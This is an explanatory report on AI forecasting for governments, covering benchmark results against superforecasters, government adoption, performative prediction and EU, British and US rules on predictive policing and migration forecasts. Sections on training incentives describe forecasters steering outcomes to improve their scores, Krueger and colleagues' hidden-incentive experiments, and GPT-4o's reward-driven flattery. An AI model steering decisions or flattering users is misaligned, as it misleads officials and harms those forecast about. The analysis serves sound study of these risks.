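ForecastBench tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, because a model tested on past events may have seen the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier claims, mentions a test on past questions in which about 1.65% of the search results leaked information. ForecastBench compares the systems with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

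*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8, so both are closer to guessing than to perfection. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score just over 61. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't, for a Brier score of about 0.097.

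In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's leading system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Parity came sooner than the institute's central estimate of November 2026, which it had given in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

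Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on an estimate of how hard each set of questions was. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

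Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and AI systems. In its summer 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). That difference could easily be chance, though four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. An AI system also won a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

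Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the market's price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the site's 527 forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat that price. An official could do about as well on those questions by looking up the price. But markets cover few of the questions a ministry might ask, and an AI system can answer the others quickly and cheaply.

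### What officials need to know

A tournament scores forecasts against what happens, including the effects of anything governments do. In the earlier peacekeeper example, the risk of fighting was 70% without peacekeepers and 20% with them. If there is a 60% chance that the ministry will send them, the best tournament forecast is 40%. But the ministry needs the 70% and 20% figures to decide whether to send them, and a forecaster could do well in tournaments without being able to supply either.

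*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to in November thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether they were better than an average smart person.

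Even a good conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause, because peacekeepers tend to go to the most dangerous places. Alexander suggests asking an AI system to forecast many combinations of circumstances, so that it compares cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would give 1,024 combinations, which an AI system could forecast but a human team could not. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works, and the method can't correct for a circumstance that nobody thought to include.

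The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can measure what a decision caused by reloading a saved game, changing only that decision and replaying the game many times, which is impossible with a real war. It is still unclear how well skill in the game will carry over to foreign policy.

### Who uses them

Most documented government uses of language models don't involve forecasting. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a commentary on US intelligence, describes AI's role in analysis as fact-checking reports that people have drafted. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, CIA director John Ratcliffe says the agency must be "aggressive" about adopting new technology, but he was speaking about AI in general rather than forecasting. William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst,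 warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that US intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change how they work. His article is a proposal, so it isn't evidence that they use AI forecasts.

Companies make larger claims. Seerist, an American company that sells "predictive intelligence", announced that a US military service had chosen its software as a standard tool for analysing public information, and says more than 50 government agencies are customers. This is evidence that agencies have adopted the software, but not that a language model makes the forecasts or that commanders act on them. Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026) reports that Redpoint Advisors, another American firm, launched Rift, a tool that estimates the risk of conflict and protests in a country, in October 2026. The launch doesn't show that any government has used the tool.

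The evidence from Britain concerns trials and purchases. Canny Comms, a contractor, says it led a study for the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory on whether AI could improve geopolitical forecasting. A defence contract listed on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement website, covers language-processing tools meant to save a "futures team" time and so improve its forecasts.

Officials may also use chatbots informally. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the UK Ministry of Defence has no central record of AI use in these documents and leaves individual staff to check what AI produces. An official could ask a chatbot whether a ceasefire will hold and put the answer in a briefing without the ministry recording it centrally. Public evidence therefore probably understates how often governments consult AI forecasters. The clearest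 cases of officials using AI conflict forecasts still involve statistical systems such as VIEWS.

### When training rewards steering

Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power, as saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. An AI system has an incentive to make its predictions come true in this way only if its training rewards the results.

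Training on resolved questions gives no such reward directly. If developers ask a model in December to estimate the chance that fighting broke out in March, its answer can't affect whether it did. The model gets the best average score by giving its actual estimate.

This can change if a ministry acts on the model's forecasts and developers then train the model on the results. Whether it does depends on the training method. In the militia example from the previous section, where a higher forecast makes fighting more likely, ordinary retraining leads to the honest forecast of 66.7%.

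Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning* instead, in which the model tries different answers and training strengthens those that earn a better score. Here are the average scores it would find:

| Forecast | Chance of fighting | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 0.232 |
| 70% | 68% | 0.218 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.208 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

Each increase in the forecast improves the score, so this method pushes the forecast past the honest figure to 100%, which causes the most fighting. This can happen without the model understanding militias or having war as a goal.

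Learning to do this would take a lot of data. About 900 districts would have to receive each forecast before the difference between 60% and 70% stood out clearly from chance. Collecting that much data could take decades for wars, but much less time for traffic or daily police patrols.

Developers also train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can teach a model to please its readers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had become too flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. The flattery occurred in conversation, but forecasts could be especially vulnerable because a minister who hopes a ceasefire will hold can reward an optimistic forecast immediately, while evidence that it was wrong may take months to arrive.

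### The hidden incentive experiments

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed that changing the training method can be enough to make a system steer outcomes. They call an incentive *hidden* if steering would improve the system's score but training doesn't lead the system to discover this.

In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The program can therefore make a less accurate prediction now to make later predictions easier.

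With ordinary training, which corrects the program after each error, the program almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the false prediction. Programs that steered outcomes had easier numbers to predict, so they scored better and were copied more often.

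In a second test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but earned it a point in the next round. The researchers told the program to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Under population-based training it often did, even when the researchers replaced the worst copies after every round. They suggest that a cooperating copy had probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it was collecting the extra point when they compared scores. Even without competing copies, a simple learning method cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

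Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicted which articles visitors would click. Showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and visitors who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the audience changed under every training method. But population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and changed the audience faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed the audience more than equally accurate ones trained normally. Below that, they changed it less, so it seems that only fairly capable systems could take advantage of their influence on the audience.

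The researchers tried to prevent steering by rotating the copies between separate environments, so that each copy left the benefits of its steering to the next. This almost eliminated steering in the first two tests, although small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time when selection happened after every round. Rotation didn't work well on the news site.

These programs were tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers designed each world to reward steering, so the experiments can't show how likely a real adviser is to steer. They do show that testing a system before a change in its training may not reveal how it will behave afterwards. A ministry could make such a change without any technical work by trying several forecasters each year and keeping the ones with the best scores, because population-based training selects in much the same way.

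### How much influence an adviser has

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Let z(u) be the data on a person or place u now, and z_f(u) the data if the firm used model f instead. The firm's *performative power*, P, is the largest average change it could cause with any of the models available to it:

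P = max over f of the average over u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

In a war forecast, z(u) could be a district's risk of fighting. Suppose no district has peacekeepers, and sending them would cut the risk by 50 percentage points. If the adviser covers a quarter of the districts, and ministries send peacekeepers in response to 10% of its warnings, it can change the average risk by at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1.25 points. If it covers every district and ministries act on 80% of its warnings, it can change the average risk by up to 40 points. The same model could have either effect, depending on how effective the intervention is, how often institutions act on its warnings and how many of them use it.

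Hardt and colleagues prove that when a forecaster's power, P, is small, fitting existing data does nearly as well as steering. The difference in average error is at most 4LP, where L is the most the error can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the Brier score L is 1, so the adviser with a power of 0.0125 could gain at most 0.05 by steering. That is slightly more than the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people on ForecastBench, though the true gain could be much smaller. For the adviser with a power of 0.4 the formula gives 1.6, which doesn't limit the gain because a Brier score can't be higher than 1.

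An investigator can use this measure without knowing what the adviser is trying to do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that it can assess what a platform could do or what it has done. Measuring the effect of even one change to a forecast gives a minimum for the adviser's power. The Wisconsin comparison of students on either side of the high-risk line did this. An adviser can have a lot of power without doing harm, for example if its warnings prevent many wars.

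Hardt and colleagues find that competition reduces power. In one of their models, two firms that offer equally good services have no power, because people can switch. But if competing firms act together, they have as much power as a monopoly. Something similar could happen when ministries make separate decisions but all take advice from one model.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose five governments have aid workers in a peaceful country, and each will withdraw them if its AI adviser forecasts war. Each adviser has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm. The country can cope if one or two governments leave, but its health service will collapse if three or more do:

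| | Five independent advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of governments that leave | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that none leaves | 59% | 90% |
| Chance that three or more leave | 0.9% | 10% |
| Chance that all five leave | 0.001% | 10% |

Sharing an adviser makes it more likely that nothing goes wrong, but also makes a collapse about 12 times as likely. A government that audited its own adviser would find the same 10% false alarm rate whether or not the adviser was shared. If the collapse then led to fighting, the false alarm would appear correct.

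Using different companies' models would help only if the models made different mistakes. They may not, since many learn from similar text and search the same news. Forecasters who all stay close to a market price will share the market's errors. Combining more systems doesn't necessarily help. Wilson reports that in the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the ten best did. Weak entrants might explain that result just as well as shared mistakes do.

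Some governments are trying to avoid depending on one supplier. In December 2026 Britain announced a £3.1 million contract that will let its armed forces switch between AI models without replacing the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The contract isn't specifically for forecasting, but the ability to switch would help a ministry drop a model it found unreliable. It wouldn't prevent shared errors if the ministry's allies all switched to the same replacement.

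### An adviser that steers

An adviser steers when it chooses a forecast for the effect the forecast will have on the adviser's own score or ratings. Krueger and colleagues produced this behaviour in simulations, and GPT-4o's flattery shows that a reward can distort what a widely used language model tells people. Neither example involves an AI system steering a government's decisions to improve its forecasting record.

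Detecting such a case would be difficult, because a steering adviser and an honest one can both issue a high forecast that is followed by fighting. Investigators would need to know how the developers trained the model and what happened in similar places where nobody saw its forecasts. Keeping the model fixed and never training it on the results of its own advice would remove one source of the incentive to steer, but the model might still have learned during earlier training to seek good scores or approval.

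### A client that has already decided

A client who has already made up his mind can also use an honest adviser to justify his decision. Suppose a minister wants to send troops, and an AI system's estimates of the chance of war average 30%, with a standard deviation of ten points depending on how he words the question. If he asks ten times and reports only the highest answer, parliament will hear a biased forecast, about 45% on average, even though none of the ten answers was dishonest.

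Human advisers cost more than AI systems to consult repeatedly, and they might complain. They can also be frightened into agreement or silence. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that US intelligence staff are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. An AI system has no job to lose, but a client can replace it or change its instructions without anyone resigning in protest.

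Curlee's account is evidence of political pressure on people, not of officials misusing AI forecasts. Outsiders would struggle to detect such misuse if a ministry doesn't record who consulted an AI system. A complete log of questions and answers would reveal the nine forecasts the minister discarded. By Biggs's test, the forecast the minister reported did not influence his own decision, though it may have influenced parliament's.

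### An adviser that serves its client too well

An adviser can be accurate, honest and obedient and still help its client harm the people it forecasts about. This has already happened with systems simpler than language models. In Pasco County, the harm to families came from what the deputies did, so better forecasts wouldn't have protected them.

Training an AI system to follow its client's wishes more faithfully could make it less likely to steer outcomes but make this failure worse. As with the EUMigraTool, the same forecast could help a border agency stop people or a charity shelter them, and an accuracy score doesn't show which aim is better.

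The risk is greater when forecasts identify individuals. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in their model of a monopoly, a firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. An agency with a list of names and addresses can send someone to each person's home, while a forecast of total arrivals on the Western Balkan route gives it little power over any one migrant.

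## What do laws and public bodies require of forecasts that trigger action?

The EU has the most detailed rules on AI forecasts, and they depend mainly on whether a forecast is about an identifiable person. EU law bans or heavily regulates many scores given to individuals, but it places few restrictions on a map that sends officers to one neighbourhood or a forecast of total migration that helps shape a year's border policy, even if these affect far more people.

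### The ban and the feedback rule

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on personality traits or profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. Police may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linking the person to a crime.

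The ban is narrow and doesn't outlaw crime forecasting in general, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out. It took effect in February 2025, and about a year later no regulator had announced any action under it or the Act's other bans, according to the Forum.

Another provision, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, deals directly with feedback in high-risk systems that keep learning after they go into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain.

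The provision fits a police model that learns from the arrests it prompts, but it fits a conflict model less well because an unbiased forecast can still lead to misleading data if mediators prevent the war. The provision also sets no test for how much feedback is too much, and it's unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if analysts retrain it by hand once a year.

### A patrol map

The feedback rule doesn't apply to an ordinary patrol map. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act's high-risk entries for policing don't cover the mapping of places, including "predictive crime mapping systems" that give neighbourhoods a criminality score without profiling individuals. The law firm Freshfields writes that the ban also excludes predictions about places unless police use location data to profile a person.

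So the rule on feedback loops does not cover the kind of system in which researchers have studied them most. The Oakland simulation and the urn model were both about where to send officers. Under the AI Act, a police force that uses a patrol map has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, such as testing the map, logging its use or disclosing it. A map that marked individual houses might be treated differently because, according to the draft's pages on migration, finely divided statistics can still be personal data.

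The guidelines are not law, and the Commission could still change them. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, says that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026 and that regulators will use the Commission's interpretation as their starting point.

### A list of likely offenders

An EU police force that used AI to draw up a list like Pasco County's from people's criminal histories would probably break the ban. It might argue in its defence that past convictions are verifiable facts. The draft guidelines use similar reasoning to treat software that predicts reoffending by convicted prisoners as high-risk rather than banned, but most people on a list like Pasco's are not serving a sentence.

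Chicago's list is harder to classify because it was partly meant to identify likely victims. The Act classifies software that predicts who will become a victim of crime as high-risk but doesn't ban it. The European Commission recognises that such scores can help protect people but can also lead to more surveillance of them. Having an officer make the final decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, and the Act's exemption for minor tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people.

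If a list is lawful but high-risk, the developer must test the system's accuracy, manage its risks, build in automatic logging and monitor it after sale. The police force must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, assign trained staff to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. The system must also be listed in an EU register, but the entries for policing and migration are not public. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the system can ask for an explanation, subject to exceptions.

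These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses like policing and migration. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators. The ban on profiling-based crime prediction stays in force.

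A public authority that starts using a high-risk system before that date has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly first. A police force could therefore start using a list in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the new duties. The regulation's explanation of this grace period refers to changes in design and doesn't mention retraining, so the force might be able to retrain the model several times without ending the grace period. Any feedback loop would have time to develop before the rule against it applied.

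### A yearly forecast of border crossings

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding forecasts of migration movements and border crossings to the AI Act's high-risk list. Negotiators left the addition out of the final Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines now treat systems that "anticipate flows" as outside the list's migration entries, as long as nobody can identify individuals from the data.

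The AI Act clearly doesn't regulate the EU's own annual forecast of crossings, which gives one range for each route. The Act doesn't require the Commission to record the analysts' judgements, test the forecast against a simple alternative or disclose the result.

A forecast can become high-risk if officials apply it to individuals. Suppose a system calculates that many travellers on one route overstay their visas. That statistic is unregulated, but a system that uses it to flag named travellers for extra checks is high-risk. The draft treats the system as high-risk even if AI only produces the statistic and ordinary software does the flagging.

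The distinction is less convincing for cars. Software that reads number plates is high-risk if it flags a named driver as a migration risk because the journey took unusually long, but not if it uses the same data to send the car for a technical inspection, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. Passengers might not notice the difference, and the feedback could also be the same if guards found more violations among the cars they checked and the system learned from them.

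The Act's rules for high-risk systems also don't cover conflict forecasts, because foreign policy isn't among the eight areas in which it lists high-risk uses. The Act doesn't apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Britain relies on guidance

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, describe Britain's approach as mainly voluntary. The national *AI Playbook for Policing* advises forces to work out which groups a system could affect differently and to check for racial disparities. But it gives little guidance on how, and forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

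British central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since December 2024. Police forces don't have to, so a force could introduce a patrol map or a list of likely offenders without publishing one. Only two police records had appeared as of 2025.

British equality law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for bias. The same reasoning should apply to a patrol map, which makes British law stricter than the AI Act on that point. The duty could lead a force to discover that its patrols fall unequally on different groups, but wouldn't require it to find out whether they reduce crime.

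### American cities and federal agencies

Santa Cruz, California, was one of the first cities to use PredPol, and in 2020 it became the first in the US to ban predictive policing. Oakland followed in 2021. The Santa Cruz city council can still approve a system if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the technology protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias. Suppliers would struggle to meet that standard for almost any forecast, given the field evidence so far.

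City bans don't bind federal agencies. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told those agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, keep people in charge and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and could grant waivers, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. It doesn't govern city police either, so one Californian city can ban a patrol map that faces no AI-specific rule in another.

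The federal standard covers AI whose output is a *principal basis* for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This could include the Border Patrol's flags on individual drivers, but the agency might argue that a flag is only a tip and that the local officer stopped the driver for a traffic offence. A yearly forecast of crossings would be even less directly connected to a decision about a particular person.

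### Who has to record what happened next?

None of these rules appears to require a log of which forecasts officials acted on and what they did. The AI Act's logs record events in the software, such as when it ran. When the forecast is a list of names, EU data protection law also requires police to log who looked up personal data and when, and the log must make it possible to establish why. An auditor might learn from these logs that an officer opened a teenager's file, but not that deputies later visited his home.

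A useful log would be short, recording each forecast's date and probability, who saw it, what they did and what they would have done without it. For police, it would also record whether a member of the public reported each later incident or an officer discovered it. An officer's guess about what they would have done without the forecast would be unreliable, but an honest "the same" would at least reveal forecasts that had no influence.

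The AI Act makes such a record harder for developers to obtain. They must monitor high-risk systems after sale, but the Act's preamble, as reproduced by AI Act Explorer, says this monitoring should not cover "sensitive operational data" held by police. Police have good reasons to keep current patrol routes secret, but a developer who doesn't know where patrols went can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or a patrol prevented the crime. Police could share the data after a delay, or let an independent auditor examine it confidentially.

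The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The European Parliament and Council instead require the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That template could easily include a log of interventions, though developers could ignore the template.

Missing records also make existing bans harder to enforce. The Act bans "social scoring", in which a public body or a company treats people unfairly because of a score based on their behaviour or personality. According to *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if the unfair treatment results from the score. Without a record of how officials used the score, an investigator may be unable to show that link.

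### A matrix of strength and impact

*When Predictions Shape Reality* offers a matrix to help users of predictive models decide how to manage performativity. The matrix rates each system as low, medium or high on two scales. *Strength* is how far the system changes the data later used to train or judge it. *Impact* is how serious the consequences of that change are, for better or worse.

An earthquake aftershock forecast is low in both strength and impact and needs only ordinary monitoring. A music recommender has medium strength but low impact, so its owner can safely retrain it automatically. The paper recommends human governance and redesign, rather than automatic retraining, for anything with high impact, such as a bail or credit score.

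A law based on the matrix could cover a patrol map, which the AI Act leaves out. The map's place in the matrix would depend on how police used it. Its strength might be low if police only read it out at roll-call, but could be high if they sent a marked car to every box. The force would need to log its patrols to know which applied.

The paper describes its ratings as subjective and its examples as only illustrative. Its written descriptions of the three groups also leave out two of the nine cells, those with medium impact and medium or high strength. A cautious police force and a supplier eager for a sale could easily put the same map in different cells.

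A more serious problem is that the paper's definition of impact excludes consequences that don't come from performativity. In the paper's example, a hurricane forecast has negligible impact because it can't move the hurricane, even though it may save many lives. By that standard, a war forecast that every government ignored would also rate low, although ignoring it could be disastrous. The paper also applies the definition inconsistently. It rates bail scores as high-impact partly because people can lose their liberty, which would be true even if the scores never changed the data.

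### Who should choose the intervention?

*When Predictions Shape Reality* discusses the work of the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who describes two opposing views of performativity. One is that forecasters should welcome their influence and use it for good. The other is that they should predict people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first lets the forecaster's values shape the forecast, which can undermine its credibility, and the second can give up real benefits.

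Some medical researchers want developers to design models to improve outcomes, not only to predict them. As the paper notes, somebody then has to define a good outcome. For a patrol map, that could mean fewer burglaries, fewer stops of innocent people or a balance of the two. A software company has no special authority to choose, so it seems better for forecasters to estimate the risk under each option and for an elected council or minister to decide, as Santa Cruz's rule partly ensures.

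The people affected may also object to making a forecast at all. Jorgensen and colleagues asked 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to rate 13 uses of AI, with particular attention to racial bias. All three groups that rated hot spot maps called them medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks, while all four that rated individual risk scores called them unacceptable. They objected to the idea of scoring people, so a more accurate model wouldn't have resolved the objection.

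The participants weren't a representative sample. Most came through the networks of a police programme on racial inequality, and all the groups discussed the uses in the same order. The result still shows that police and community representatives can agree on where to draw a line, and they drew it in roughly the same place as the AI Act. Unlike the Act, they also wanted rigorous checks on maps.

Community groups and public officials can draw different conclusions from the same evidence of bias. Jorgensen and colleagues cite interviews about a crime-prediction algorithm in Chicago, in which community groups used such evidence to argue for liberation and healing, while public officials used it to reaffirm existing power structures. In another project, on a crime map, community members were more likely than experts to question why anyone wanted the tool. If a police force consulted them only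 after buying the software, that question would come too late to affect the purchase.

### Who can contest a forecast?

A person on a high-risk list will have the clearest rights in Europe, though someone who doesn't know about the list can't easily use them. Under the 2026 amendment, equality and human rights bodies can help by asking the regulator for documents about a system, which the regulator must obtain from the developer or the police if necessary.

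Residents of a predicted hot spot have far fewer legal remedies. Someone stopped by police there can challenge the stop, but can't use the AI Act to demand an explanation of the map, because the Act doesn't classify the map as high-risk. If patrols also distort the records used to draw the next map, there is no single decision that anyone could appeal. A right for residents to request an independent audit would suit this problem better than an individual right to an explanation.

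Migrants are in an even weaker position. Those who take a longer and more dangerous route because of a border operation can't dispute the EU's yearly forecast as governments can in the Council, and they can't see its details, which are classified.
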